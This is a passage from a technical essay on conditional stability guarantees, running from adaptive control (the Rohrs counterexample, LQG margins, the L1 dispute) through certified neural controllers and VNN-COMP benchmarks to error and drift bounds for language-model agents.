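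This is never negative, so k can only grow. Without a disturbance, z would soon reach zero and k would stop. With the disturbance, feedback shrinks z to 3/(1 + 2k) but never to zero. Rohrs and colleagues set γ to 1, which gives

dk/dt = 9/(1 + 2k)².

So (1 + 2k)³ rises by 54 every second, starting at about 12. It takes roughly 800 seconds to reach about 43,100, the point at which k passes 17.03. In the simulation of about 1,100 seconds, the output appeared to settle with a small error for a long time before it went unstable.

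A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance, so a disturbance of 0.3 would take about 22 hours to cause it, and the motor would run smoothly throughout a one-hour test. Rohrs and colleagues also tried sinusoidal disturbances with a constant command, and the gain drifted at every frequency they tested.

The failure required two broken assumptions. The disturbance made the gain drift upwards, and the neglected dynamics made the loop unstable at high gain. In the first-order model, the gain would still have drifted, but the loop would have remained stable.

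Rohrs and colleagues found that the loop could also become unstable without a disturbance. They commanded a small constant speed plus a sinusoid of amplitude 1.85 at 16.1 radians per second. At that frequency the real system responds in the opposite direction to the command, so the adaptation law's corrections reinforced the error. The oscillation grew and the loop went unstable within about 20 seconds, although both gains were still within the range that would be stable if they were fixed. With a slightly larger sinusoid at 8 radians per second, the system remained stable.

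They concluded that engineers could not use the published algorithms with confidence on systems with neglected dynamics, and every physical system has some.

### A bound on what the model leaves out

For fixed gains, the designer can repair the proof without learning the second factor exactly. She needs a bound D(ω) on the relative error of her system model at each frequency ω, which she might get by shaking the motor at many frequencies and measuring its response. The loop is certain to be stable if, at every frequency,

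D(ω) × 2k/√(ω² + (1 + 2k)²) < 1.

The fraction measures how strongly the modelled loop responds at frequency ω. If the product is below 1, any signal that the modelling error introduces weakens with each trip around the loop and dies away. The neglected factor must also be stable on its own, as it is here.

| Bound on the relative error | Gains the condition allows |
|---|---|
| Exact at every frequency | k below 17.0 |
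| 20 per cent too large at every frequency | k below 8.7 |
| A flat 116 per cent at all frequencies | k below 3.1 |
| 20 per cent too small at every frequency | any positive k |

The motor needs only k = 1 to match the reference model, and even the flat bound allows that gain. If the bound is too small, the condition allows gains that destabilise the real system. The designer has replaced the false assumption that the model omits nothing with one she can test, but the guarantee still depends on the quality of her measurements.

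The condition covers only fixed gains, so it doesn't apply to the run at 16.1 radians per second, which went unstable while the gains were within their limits. Much later, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved a theorem for changing gains in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. They add a projection to the adaptation law, which blocks any adjustment that would take a gain beyond a preset bound, and prove that every signal then stays bounded for any command and for a class of neglected dynamics that includes Rohrs's. They note that most earlier answers to Rohrs were qualitative or applied only near an operating point. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, use projection on larger linear systems in which sensors measure every state.

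The new theorem is weaker than the old one. It guarantees that the signals remain finite, but not that the error goes to zero. A motor that oscillates forever within some bound would satisfy it. The 2019 survey *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* adds that guarantees generally no longer hold from every starting state once the analysis includes neglected dynamics and input limits.

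### Changing the adaptation law

Other repairs stop the drift itself. One is leakage, also known as σ-modification, which constantly pulls the gain back towards zero. In the example with the constant disturbance, the law becomes

dk/dt = z² − σk.

With σ = 0.01, the gain settles at about 5.8, where the two terms balance. Another repair is a dead zone, which stops adaptation while the error is small enough that a disturbance could have caused it. If adaptation stops once z falls to 0.5, the gain stops at 2.5.

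Both repairs assume that the disturbance is not too large. A constant disturbance would still push the gain past 17.03 if it were above about 14.5 with this leakage, or above about 17.5 with this dead zone. Both repairs also reduce accuracy, since the dead zone allows a permanent error and leakage pulls the gain away from the right value even when there is no disturbance. The textbook *Adaptive Control: Algorithms, Analysis and Applications* (2024) combines a dead zone with normalisation, which scales signals by their recent size so that the designer can treat neglected dynamics as a bounded disturbance. Its proof that the signals stay bounded applies only when the neglected dynamics are small enough.

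In a commentary printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, Åström gave a different explanation of the drift. A constant command doesn't contain enough information to determine two gains. In the motor example, the output settles at the commanded speed whenever

g = k + 0.5.

The correct pair, k = 1 and g = 1.5, satisfies this equation, but so do k = 20 and g = 20.5, which would make the real motor unstable. Since every pair on this line gives the same steady speed, a small disturbance can push the gains along it. A command that varies enough to determine all the gains is called persistently exciting. Here a slow sinusoid would determine both gains, because the size and timing of the motor's response provide two measurements.

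The frequency of the excitation also matters. The command at 16.1 radians per second was also persistently exciting in the usual sense, but it destabilised the system. Rohrs and colleagues warned that excitation was not a complete remedy, because the error or disturbance it allows the system to withstand may be extremely small. Engineers also can't always choose the command. Airline passengers, for example, would object to repeated oscillations made only to help the controller learn its gains. Åström suggested monitoring the excitation and, when there is too little, either adding a test signal or switching adaptation off.

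Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, reviews these problems and others, including bursting, in which gains drift during a long quiet period until the loop starts to oscillate. The oscillation excites the system enough to correct the gains, the loop settles, and the drift begins again. Another problem is that a model fitted while one controller is running may be valid only for similar controllers. For instance, the first-order motor equation predicts the loop well at k = 0.65 but not at k = 20, so an adaptation law that relies on it to make a large change in gain may cause instability. Anderson argues that people need explanations of these failures, along with remedies, before they can trust adaptive control.

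### Optimal controllers with no guaranteed margin

Controllers in other fields could also be provably stable on the system model and fragile on the real machine. A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) uses the feedback that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. If sensors measure every state, it has a guaranteed safety margin. According to Ursu and Toader, the loop remains stable if the real gain is at least half the assumed gain.

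Engineers can rarely measure every state, so they add a Kalman filter, which estimates the missing ones from noisy measurements. Combining the filter with a linear-quadratic regulator is called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. The combined controller is still optimal and stable on the system model, but *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) reports that it has no guaranteed stability margins.

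Doyle proved this with a two-state example. Let m be the ratio of the real gain to the assumed gain, so that m = 1 if the model is right. Stability requires

m < 1 + 1/(df),

where f depends on how heavily the designer penalises errors and d on how much noise she assumes. If both equal 10, the loop becomes unstable when the real gain is 1 per cent too high. Larger penalties and more assumed noise shrink the margin towards zero. Neither number can be less than 4, so even the best choice in this example tolerates an error of only about 6 per cent. According to Doyle, control engineers had often treated these same adjustments as informal ways to make a design less sensitive to errors.

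The example means that designers must check each LQG controller for fragility, as Doyle told them to, though it doesn't imply that every one is fragile. As a repair, he suggested designing the filter as if there were additional noise, an idea that became part of loop transfer recovery. In his example, if the designer treats this noise as entering with the control signal and assumes that it is extremely strong, the loop can tolerate a gain more than 100 times too high, but the filter is no longer optimal for the actual noise.

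### The dispute over L1 adaptive control

Designers want gains to adapt quickly, especially after a sudden failure, but fast adaptation usually makes a loop fragile. Hovakimyan and colleagues illustrate this with a one-state system subject to an unknown disturbance. The standard adaptive controller acts as an integrator with gain γ. For large γ, the loop tolerates a delay of only about 1/γ seconds. That is 10 milliseconds for γ = 100 and 0.1 milliseconds for γ = 10,000, which is shorter than the delay in many sensors and computers.

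In L1 adaptive control, engineers place a low-pass filter between the adaptation and the actuator, so that only the slower part of each correction reaches the machine. The method is named after the L1 norm, which measures how much a system can magnify the peak of a signal. The stability condition uses this norm and requires a known bound on the uncertainty. Hovakimyan and colleagues say this design separates the speed of adaptation from robustness. In their example, the system can tolerate a gain nearly twice as high as assumed even when adaptation is extremely fast. Engineers can run the adaptation as fast as the computer allows and choose the filter with the usual methods for linear systems.

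In *L1–"Adaptive" Control Always Converges to a Linear PI Control*, Ortega and Panteley show that the L1 controller, in the form they analyse, is equivalent to a PI controller plus a disturbance that dies away. A PI controller is an old design that responds to the present error and its accumulated total, with fixed gains. If the PI controller can't stabilise a system, the L1 controller can't either. A related paper is *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control* (2014).

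The equations that Hovakimyan and colleagues give for their one-state system partly support this. Suppose the command is zero and the filter has bandwidth c, so that it mainly passes frequencies below c. As adaptation becomes infinitely fast, the control signal approaches

u = −c(x + ∫x dt),

which is a PI controller with both gains equal to c. They acknowledge a close relationship with disturbance observers, an established type of linear controller.

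In *L1-Adaptive Control*, Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues (2014) analyse a simple system in which sensors measure every state. They conclude that the L1 filter worsens both performance and the bounds on robustness compared with a standard adaptive controller. They add that, contrary to the claims made for L1 control, very high adaptation rates can cause numerical problems and make the loop less robust to neglected dynamics.

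Hovakimyan's group rejected both sets of criticisms and published rebuttals. In *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control*, the proponents explain that, unlike an ordinary PI controller, theirs integrates a prediction error and filters the result, which lets it compensate for rapid changes. They also cite flight tests in which an L1 controller flew a small-scale NASA transport aircraft with a single set of design parameters, even beyond the stall, as its speed fell from 80 knots to 40.

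The flight tests are good evidence that the controller works on a difficult machine, but they don't show that it works because it adapts. Testing that would require flying the same aircraft with the equivalent PI controller. The critics have the better argument about the simple linear cases they analyse, but it doesn't necessarily extend to nonlinear systems that change quickly. Experts with the theorems in front of them disagreed strongly even about a system with one state variable. It is easier to check whether such a proof is valid than to agree on whether the controller is better than the alternative.

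### Did the proofs mislead?

Critics of formal guarantees can make a strong case from this history. The proofs established global stability only under an assumption that no physical machine satisfies. Engineers who took "global" to mean "safe under all conditions" would have been badly wrong. Rohrs and colleagues also saw the sensitivity to disturbances and neglected dynamics in simulations before they could explain it analytically. Some people evidently trusted the proofs too much, since Åström thanked Rohrs for sticking his neck out as a young researcher and challenging "the adaptive establishment".

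However, the theorems were true. "Global" described the set X, which included every starting state and every value of the unknown parameters, but only for systems of the assumed form. Each theorem stated its assumption about relative degree, so critics could check that assumption against real systems. Theory then explained why the gain drifts, where the loop becomes unstable and at what frequency it oscillates. A simulation alone would not have shown that a disturbance too small to cause trouble in an hour could destabilise the motor the next day. The same theory led to projection and to gain limits that a designer can calculate.

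The X-15 is also evidence against the idea that engineers would have done better without proofs. Its MH-96 controller had no stability proof and flew successfully many times, but its rule for adjusting the gain failed when a fault changed the aircraft. Investigators had no written list of assumptions to check, and Dydek and colleagues were still reconstructing the failure four decades later. On balance, the history supports using proofs to find and repair faults more than it supports relying on them without testing the real machine.

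Rohrs and colleagues wrote in 1985 that, until someone solved the problem, engineers should consider adaptive controllers only where they could guarantee stable control by other means, such as a backup controller known to be stable. For the motor, a monitor that switched to the backup whenever k approached 17 would have detected the slow drift, but not the instability at 16.1 radians per second, because the gains stayed within their limits. To detect that instability, the monitor would have had to check for the growing oscillation itself, as the MH-96 did.

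## Whether certified neural controllers match the systems they control

Rohrs's motor became unstable because the designer's equation left out fast dynamics. Neural controllers are even harder to analyse because nobody can work through a trained network by hand. Researchers can now prove stability for small neural controllers, but each proof still depends on a model of the controlled system. One widely used benchmark for these proofs uses a small neural network as that model.

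### Training a controller together with its certificate

Researchers usually train two networks at once. The controller maps the state x to a control signal, and the second network maps x to V(x), a candidate Lyapunov function. If f(x) is the state's velocity under that controller in the system model, then V changes at the rate ∇V(x)·f(x), where ∇V is the gradient of V.

Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, penalise violations of the Lyapunov conditions at sampled states. Apart from weighting factors, the two penalties at a state x are

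max(0, ε|x|² − V(x)) and max(0, ∇V(x)·f(x) + ε|x|²),

where ε is a small positive margin. The first is zero if V is positive enough and the second if V falls fast enough. Take ε = 0.01 and a state with |x|² = 0.25. If V falls there at a rate of 0.1, the second penalty is zero. If V rises at a rate of 0.02, the penalty is 0.0225. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the average penalty. Some conditions need no penalty because the designers build them in. For example, subtracting the second network's output at zero makes V(0) exactly zero whatever the weights are.

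The choice of training states matters a great deal. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) train a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, a system with four state variables, in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*. The region of attraction they found fills less than 1 per cent of the final training box, so random sampling would mostly pick states outside it.

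They get around this with a theorem by the mathematician Vladimir Zubov. It describes a function W that is zero at the desired state, stays below 1 throughout the region of attraction and approaches 1 at its edge. For Tedrake's cubic system, dx/dt = −x + x³, one such function is

W = x²/(2 − x²),

which reaches 1 at x = 1 and x = −1, exactly where the true region ends. The cart and pole have no such simple formula, so Li and colleagues train V to approximate W. They draw some training states from where V is below a threshold and others from where V is close to 1, so that the networks learn from both sides of the edge. They also simulate trajectories and enlarge the training box to contain the ones that converge.

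In a second stage, a program searches for counterexamples by starting from many states and repeatedly moving each one in the direction that increases the violation. It then trains the networks on the counterexamples it finds.

Li and colleagues also tried leaving out the second stage. Every run for the cart and pole then passed a test on sampled trajectories, but the search also found violations of the Lyapunov condition in every run. With both stages, the search found none and the verifier completed a proof each time. A violation means that V is not a valid certificate, even if the pole never falls over, so the only evidence of stability is the sampled trajectories.

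### The condition and the hole in the middle

The verifier has to cover every state in a region. Many researchers use dReal, a solver that relies on interval bounds and repeated splitting. Li and colleagues use the faster alpha-beta-CROWN.

Let Ω be the box of states under study, and let c₁ < c₂ be two levels of V. Li and colleagues ask the verifier to prove that

- ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 at every x in Ω with c₁ < V(x) ≤ c₂;
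- f(x) points into Ω at every x on the surface of the box with V(x) ≤ c₂.

Together these imply that a system starting in Ω with V at or below c₂ stays in that set, reaches the smaller set where V is at most c₁ in finite time, and never leaves it. This is weaker than asymptotic stability, because the state might circle inside the smaller set forever.

The verification leaves out the region around the equilibrium for two reasons. First, interval bounds can't prove a strict inequality that becomes an equality at one point. In the cubic system, x² − x⁴ must be positive, but on the interval from 0 to 0.1 the method gives a lower bound of −0.0001. Halving the interval raises this to about −0.000006, and no amount of splitting makes it positive on the piece that contains zero. Second, the trained V of Li and colleagues may not be exactly zero at the equilibrium, in which case the condition fails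 at some states nearby.

The omitted set takes up less than 0.1 per cent of the certified region's volume in their examples, but in several dimensions a set with little volume can still be wide. In four dimensions, a set with the same shape as the region and a thousandth of its volume is 18 per cent as wide.

Hu and colleagues use a second proof to cover the region around the equilibrium that the solver skipped. Close to the equilibrium the system is almost linear, and a quadratic Lyapunov function shows that the linear part is stable. Within some radius, the nonlinear remainder is too small to undo that stability. If that radius is larger than the skipped region's, the two proofs together leave no gap. For a controller that levitates an iron ball, the solver skipped a radius of 0.04 in scaled units, and the second proof covered a radius of 0.0617.

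However, the second figure depends on the maximum curvature of the closed-loop equations, which Hu and colleagues estimate by taking the largest value among densely sampled points. The two proofs would still join if the true maximum were up to 54 per cent higher than the estimate. The argument also uses the estimate at a larger radius than the one they sampled. A verifier could bound the curvature rigorously, so the gap looks repairable, but for now one step in the formal proof relies on sampling.

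A certificate can also fail at the equilibrium itself. Li and colleagues examined the networks that Wang and Fazlyab had released with an earlier method. One controlled a double integrator, which behaves like a cart on a frictionless track with acceleration u. The cart can rest at its target only if u is zero there, but the network returned 0.3733, which would push the cart away. The target was therefore not an equilibrium, and a theorem about convergence to it could not apply. None of the released networks made its target an equilibrium.

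### Results on a cart, a quadrotor and an iron ball

Proof time grows steeply with the number of state variables. A quadrotor is a small aircraft with four rotors, and its planar version moves only in a vertical plane. The table gives some of Li and colleagues' results for these systems.

| System | State variables | Evidence | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a strong motor | 2 | Proof of the full condition | 3.6 seconds (dReal took 25 minutes) |
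| Cart and pole | 4 | Proof of the full condition | 21 hours (dReal returned no answer) |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Proof that the state never leaves one set | 58 hours |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | More than a million sampled trajectories | No proof |

The proof for the planar quadrotor covers only a thin shell of states, where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. Since V decreases throughout this shell, a quadrotor that starts in the region the shell encloses can't leave, but the proof doesn't show that the quadrotor ever settles into a hover. A search for violations over a much larger region found none.

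In twelve dimensions, the search often still found violations after long training, yet every sampled trajectory converged. By the 3/n rule, a million successes support a failure rate below about 3 in a million for starting states drawn the same way. This is good evidence about typical starting states, but weak evidence about one chosen to cause a crash.

Hu and colleagues model the iron ball with three state variables: the magnetic flux in the coil, the air gap and the ball's momentum. The solver's check covered a box of states in which the gap is within 1.5 millimetres of its 7-millimetre target and the ball moves at up to about 9 centimetres per second. The certified region of attraction is a level set of V inside that box. Hu and colleagues don't report how long the proof took.

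The method is meant for systems whose equations the designer doesn't fully know. The designer supplies a library of terms that may appear in the equations and estimates their coefficients from data. For the ball, 50 samples were enough, but they came from simulating the same equations that the library was built to fit.

Both papers report only numerical experiments. A real coil warms up in use, and about 25 degrees of warming raises the resistance of copper by 10 per cent. The ball needs 2.84 volts to rest at its target height, according to the published equations, and the controller supplies exactly that voltage when the ball is there. With the warmer coil, the ball would need 3.12 volts. The controller might still hold the ball a little off target, but the theorem is about a resting point that no longer exists. Li and colleagues found the same defect in the earlier networks.

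### The VNN-COMP stability benchmark

LSNC-ReLU, a problem set in the annual neural network verification competition VNN-COMP, concerns the Lyapunov stability of a neural controller for a planar quadrotor. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the alpha-beta-CROWN team built it by replacing the quadrotor's equations with a shallow neural network trained to approximate them. The original equations contain sines and cosines, which many verifiers handle badly or not at all, whereas the only nonlinear function in the resulting problem is ReLU, max(0, x).

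The result is tiny by machine-learning standards. The organisers list it as having six inputs and 275 parameters. Each of the 80 instances is a check of whether the Lyapunov condition holds on a randomly chosen ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂.

Of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, only alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck proved the condition on any ring in this set. Both solved all 80 instances, proving the condition on 68 rings and finding violations on the other 12. Each proof took alpha-beta-CROWN 13 to 16 seconds and Vibecheck 9 to 12 seconds. Two other tools, NNV and PyRAT, found nine and eight of the violations, respectively.

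These proofs took seconds, while the proof for the planar quadrotor's actual equations took 58 hours. The difference suggests why benchmark designers prefer a stand-in made of simple pieces, but the ratio doesn't measure a speed-up because the controllers and the conditions also differ.

The tools are also improving quickly. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the alpha-beta-CROWN team reported that a new technique had more than halved the running time for verifying neural Lyapunov functions. A year later Vibecheck matched alpha-beta-CROWN on the stability set, although its developers had written it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

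Another set in the 2026 competition, cersyve, contains safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools solved all 12 instances, proving six certificates valid and the other six invalid. So trained certificates are often wrong, and verifiers are good at detecting the errors when the system is small.

The scores measure how well the tools analyze the networks they receive. A tool would score just as well if the network that models the quadrotor were inaccurate.

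### From the benchmark to a flying machine

To conclude from a proved ring that a particular quadrotor is stable, someone would have to establish all of the following:

1. The small network matches the planar equations to a known accuracy. The benchmark's description gives no bound on the error.
2. Nothing goes wrong between time steps. Li and colleagues note that the training method behind the benchmark works in discrete time, whereas a quadrotor moves continuously.
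3. The planar result carries over to three dimensions, where the aircraft has 12 state variables and can also roll and turn.
4. The equations include the forces that matter. The planar equations that Li and colleagues use contain thrust and gravity but no drag, wind or disturbance from the nearby ground.
5. The rotors deliver the commanded thrust immediately. Real motors need time to change speed, and a lag of this kind helped to destabilise Rohrs's example.
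6. The controller knows the true position, angle and speed, although a real one works from noisy sensor readings.
7. The constants fit this aircraft. Li and colleagues use a mass of 486 grams, and a camera or a larger battery would change it.
8. The flight computer runs the same function that the verifier analysed.

The first step is purely mathematical, because the network and the equations are both exactly defined. A verifier could bound the difference between them over the whole box. VNN-COMP includes a similar task, LinearizeNN, in which tools check whether a neural controller for a taxiing aircraft stays within a set margin of a simpler linear model. Nine tools solved all 60 instances in 2026. Most of the other steps need physical measurements, and the third needs a new proof for a system with twice as many variables.

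LinearizeNN also uses a stand-in, in this case for camera images. The taxiing controller steers by these images, which have too many pixels for the set of possible runway scenes to be described mathematically. The benchmark therefore joins the controller to a second network that generates an image from the aircraft's position and heading. Two further inputs, each between −0.8 and 0.8, represent every other change in the surroundings. A proof covers all the images that this generator can produce, but a real camera may capture things that the generator never produces, such as a wet runway or a parked truck.

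Researchers don't always write such assumptions down. Hu and colleagues list three numbered assumptions, none of them about the neural networks: the designer knows a library that contains the right terms, the data are varied enough to determine the coefficients, and the noise in the data has a known bound. They also require the networks to be smooth near the equilibrium, but they mention this only in the middle of the derivation, and in their equations they assume without comment that the controller receives the exact state.

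### How a disturbance bound covers a mismatch

Control theorists have a standard reply to lists like the one above. The model needn't be exact, they say, if the proof allows for a disturbance. Suppose that the state really moves with velocity f(x) + w, where w stands for everything the model gets wrong and its size never exceeds B. Then V changes at a rate of at most

∇V(x)·f(x) + B|∇V(x)|.

V still decreases wherever this is negative, so the certificate holds there for every w within the bound. In the cubic system with V = x²/2, the condition becomes

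B < |x| − |x|³.

| Bound B on the mismatch | Starts the proof covers | Where the state ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | \|x\| below 1 | At the target |
| 0.05 | \|x\| below 0.97 | Within about 0.05 of it |
| 0.2 | \|x\| below 0.88 | Within about 0.21 of it |
| 0.4 | None | No guarantee |

The mathematics is sound, and a single bound on the disturbance can account for drag, wind and a poorly fitted network together. Allowing for these disturbances makes the certified region smaller and the resting point less accurate. If the disturbance exceeds a threshold, about 0.385 here, the proof gives no guarantee.

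A fixed bound works less well for errors that grow with the motion. In Rohrs's example, the difference between the model and the motor grew with the oscillation, so a bound measured while the motor ran smoothly would soon have been too small. Similarly, drag roughly quadruples when speed doubles.

This makes large certified regions harder to trust. Li and colleagues report a region for the planar quadrotor that is on average more than 150,000 times the volume of the best earlier one, though most of it is supported by a search for violations rather than a proof. In the added states, the aircraft is further from a steady hover, tilting more steeply and moving faster. A model without drag is least accurate there, and engineers are least likely to have flight data. Enlarging the certified region therefore requires a larger B and measurements in conditions that test pilots avoid.

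### Where the bound comes from

Hu and colleagues extend their method to noisy data by proving stability for every set of coefficients consistent with the data and an assumed noise bound. They demonstrate this on a simulated pendulum, where they generated the noise themselves and so know that it is at most 0.01 in each measured rate of change.

Someone with a real pendulum would have to find the bound some other way, and a bound of 0.01 is hard to meet. This pendulum has a mass of 0.1 kilograms and a length of 2 metres, so dry friction of only 0.004 newton-metres in the hinge would change its acceleration by the full 0.01. That friction is about 0.2 per cent of the maximum torque from gravity. The library has no term for dry friction, so no choice of coefficients could represent it. The proof covers errors in the coefficients that come from noisy data, but not a force missing from the library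 or a gust during operation.

Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help. Hu and colleagues bound the total noise over all the samples, and this bound grows with the square root of the number of samples, from 0.1 for 50 to about 0.45 for 1,000. They find that more samples make the proof harder, although they could still certify the pendulum with 1,000. A worst-case bound must allow for all the errors pointing the same way, even though independent errors would be expected to average out.

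Engineers often fly the machine, record the difference between its measured and predicted motion, and take B from the largest value. The theorem requires |w| ≤ B at every moment, but the data can only limit how often |w| is likely to exceed B. If none of 10,000 independent measurements exceeded B, the true rate of exceeding it is below about 3 in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence. A quadrotor whose controller updates 100 times a second takes 360,000 steps in an hour, so the data are consistent with up to about 108 violations per hour. For a 95 per cent chance of an hour without any violation, the rate would have to be no higher than about 1 in 7 million. Showing that by measurement would take about 21 million independent samples without a violation.

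Even these figures are optimistic. At 100 readings a second, engineers could collect 10,000 in less than two minutes, all from the same flight in the same weather. Those readings are closer to one sample of the wind than to 10,000. If all the test flights took place on calm days, the data would support no conclusion about windy ones, however many readings there were.

How much a safety margin helps depends on the distribution of the disturbance. Suppose engineers set B at a level that 1 measurement in 10,000 exceeds, and then double it. If the disturbance follows a bell curve, the chance of exceeding the new bound is below one in a trillion per measurement. If large disturbances are more common, and the chance of exceeding a given size falls only as the inverse square of that size, the chance drops only to 1 in 40,000. Ten thousand measurements contain very few extreme values, so they can't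 reliably distinguish the two cases.

Exceeding B doesn't necessarily cause a crash. V may rise during a short gust and fall again afterwards, as long as the state stays within the certified region. A runtime monitor can also trigger a backup controller when the measured mismatch exceeds B. Some bounds come from physical limits or operating rules rather than sampling. A motor can't draw more current than its supply delivers, and an operator can ground the aircraft when the wind exceeds a limit. The operator then needs to trust only the wind gauge and a forecast for the next few minutes, which is much easier than bounding every wind the aircraft might meet.

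## Stability claims about language models and agents

Researchers have begun to publish theorems that guarantee bounded error, or success, for systems built on language models. Like the other guarantees, these are conditional, and each depends mainly on one assumption about how the model behaves. A wind gauge can show whether a gust has exceeded its assumed bound, but it is harder to say what to measure when the disturbance is a language model's mistake.

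### Language-model error as a bounded disturbance

The usual starting point is input-to-state stability. A system with state x and disturbance w has this property if

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |w| so far)

for every starting state and every disturbance. The function β shrinks to zero over time. The function γ is zero when there is no disturbance and grows with the size of w. The effect of the starting state therefore fades, and what remains depends only on how large the disturbance has been.

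Suppose a language model chooses the target speed r for the motor, which follows dy/dt = −3y + 3r. If the right target is r₀ and the model asks for r₀ + w, then the speed error e = y − r₀ satisfies de/dt = −3e + 3w, and

|e(t)| ≤ |e(0)|e^(−3t) + largest |w|.

If the model's target is never wrong by more than 5 revolutions per minute, the motor's speed error shrinks to at most 5.

Du and Chan generalise this to a language model that sets the parameters of a certified controller. They write each parameter as an ideal value plus an error, and treat a hallucination as a bounded disturbance. They assume a known limit on the probability that the error exceeds any given size, and that the controller's output changes by at most a constant times the error. Under these assumptions, if the loop is input-to-state stable, its state ends up in a region whose size depends on the size of the model's errors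 and the time between calls to it. They call this "a design template, not a theorem", because each designer has to supply the assumptions.

Other parts of their analogy are easier to test. They treat a slow answer as a delay, a failed call as a lost packet and the conversion to tokens as rounding, and engineers can measure all of these. But they acknowledge that language models lack the boundedness and smoothness that analyses of other learned controllers rely on.

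Making large errors rare doesn't rule them out over a long run, as with the quadrotor's disturbances. If an engineer calls the model every 30 seconds and each answer independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too far off, the chance of a day without such an answer is about 6 per cent.

The assumption about the controller can fail even when the model outputs a single number. If the model chooses the gain k and the controller applies u = −ky, an error w in the gain changes u by wy. That change grows with y, so bounding it requires knowing that y stays bounded, which the theorem was meant to show.

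Free text has no obvious measure of error. "Send the passport" and "Don't send the passport" differ by one word. Software can turn sentences into vectors and measure the distance between them, and that distance may have a maximum, but instructions that are close together can have very different consequences.

A usable bound has to come from whatever limits what the model's text can do. If the software accepts only target speeds from 0 to 100, and the right speed lies in that range, the error is at most 100 whatever the model writes. Engineers can test the range check thoroughly, and the proof needs no assumption about the model. But the bound is loose, and tightening it leaves the model less to decide. Proof-Carrying Contracts makes the same tradeoff for an agent's purchases and bookings.

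Du and Chan sort systems by the language model's role. The strongest guarantees apply when the model works offline and engineers verify the result before use, as with LLM4PLC, which writes code for industrial controllers. RT-2, a model that directly outputs a robot's actions, has essentially no formal guarantee. Du and Chan identify the lack of Lyapunov proofs for control loops containing language models as the field's main gap.

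### Drift and the limits of reflection

Many agents try to improve through reflection. The model writes a critique of its last attempt, stores it in a memory and reads it before the next attempt. Its weights don't change, and some of the notes are wrong. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection*, describe the agent's shortfall from its best possible performance as an error between 0 and 1. They assume a drift condition:

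expected next error ≤ (1 − g) × current error + v.

Here g is the share of the error that good notes remove at each step, and v is the error that bad notes add. Applying the condition T times to a starting error e₀ gives an expected error of at most

(1 − g)^T × e₀ + (v/g) × (1 − (1 − g)^T).

The first term dies away, leaving v/g, the level at which correction and harm balance.

With g = 0.2 and v = 0.1, the limit is 0.5. Starting from 0.9, the bound falls to 0.82, then 0.756, and is about 0.54 after ten steps. If g drops to 0.05, the limit rises to 2, which gives no information because the error can't exceed 1. The theorem already stops being useful when g falls to 0.1, where correction only matches harm and the limit is 1. The value of g could fall this far if an agent fixes its easy mistakes first and has only hard ones left.

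Chen and colleagues prove that v/g is the best possible bound under this condition alone, because a system that satisfies the condition with equality ends up with an error of exactly v/g. A real agent's error may be lower. To prove that the error must stay above some level, they must also assume that harmful notes keep adding at least a minimum amount to the error.

To test that assumption, Chen and colleagues propose regressing the next error on the current one. An engineer would run the agent many times, grade it at every step and fit a straight line to the results. The slope estimates 1 − g and the intercept estimates v. The same method can estimate the rates in the upper bound. This makes the assumptions unusually easy to test, but the fit has two weaknesses.

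The line describes an average, but the theorem requires the inequality to hold after every possible history. A group of tasks with g = 0.05 could go unnoticed among easier ones.

Noisy grading also flattens the fitted line. If a fifth of the variation in the measured errors is random noise, a true slope of 0.95 is estimated as about 0.76, so the estimate of g is about 0.24 instead of 0.05. The estimate of v rises too, and the two changes together pull v/g towards the average error in the data. An agent whose error is still climbing can therefore look as if it will soon level off.

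Chen and colleagues avoided noisy grading in one experiment by using the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, where a program can calculate the fewest steps to the next delivery. They fitted rates to three runs of an agent with a filter on its notes, then used those rates to predict the errors in two other runs. The predictions correlated with the results at 0.94. This is good evidence that the rates carry over between runs of the same game, though Chen and colleagues make no claim about states they didn't observe.

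### Filtering the notes

Chen and colleagues prove that a filter that reads only the agent's text can't reliably reject bad notes, because the model could write exactly the same notes in two environments where every note that helps in one does harm in the other. For instance, a note that a server accepts five requests a second may be true of one server and false of another.

Suppose the error starts at 0.3, a helpful note halves it, and a harmful note halves its distance from 1. Accepting a note gives an error of 0.15 in the environment where it helps and 0.65 in the one where it harms. The average is 0.4, worse than the starting error. The filter receives the same text in both environments and behaves the same way, so it can't improve both. A filter that tests the server can distinguish the two environments and keep only the helpful notes.

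The theorem concerns the worst case, so a text-only judge may still help on ordinary tasks. A judge can also do well when the text contains everything needed to check it, as a complete proof does.

With access to outside tests, the agent can keep only the notes that reduce its measured error. Chen and colleagues prove that this error then goes to zero if the model always has some chance of proposing an improvement and each accepted note removes, on average, at least a fixed share of the error. The first condition fails if the model doesn't know how to fix a particular bug. Even when both conditions hold, the result covers only the errors that the tests detect.

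### Retrying until a verifier accepts

*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar assumption about the model's ability to support a theorem about the number of attempts. In its setup, a language model works with a program verifier in four stages. The model generates code, gets it to compile, finds invariants (statements that remain true on every pass through a loop) and submits the result to an automatic solver. The theorem assumes that each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, independently of earlier attempts, and that the model repeats a stage after a failure.

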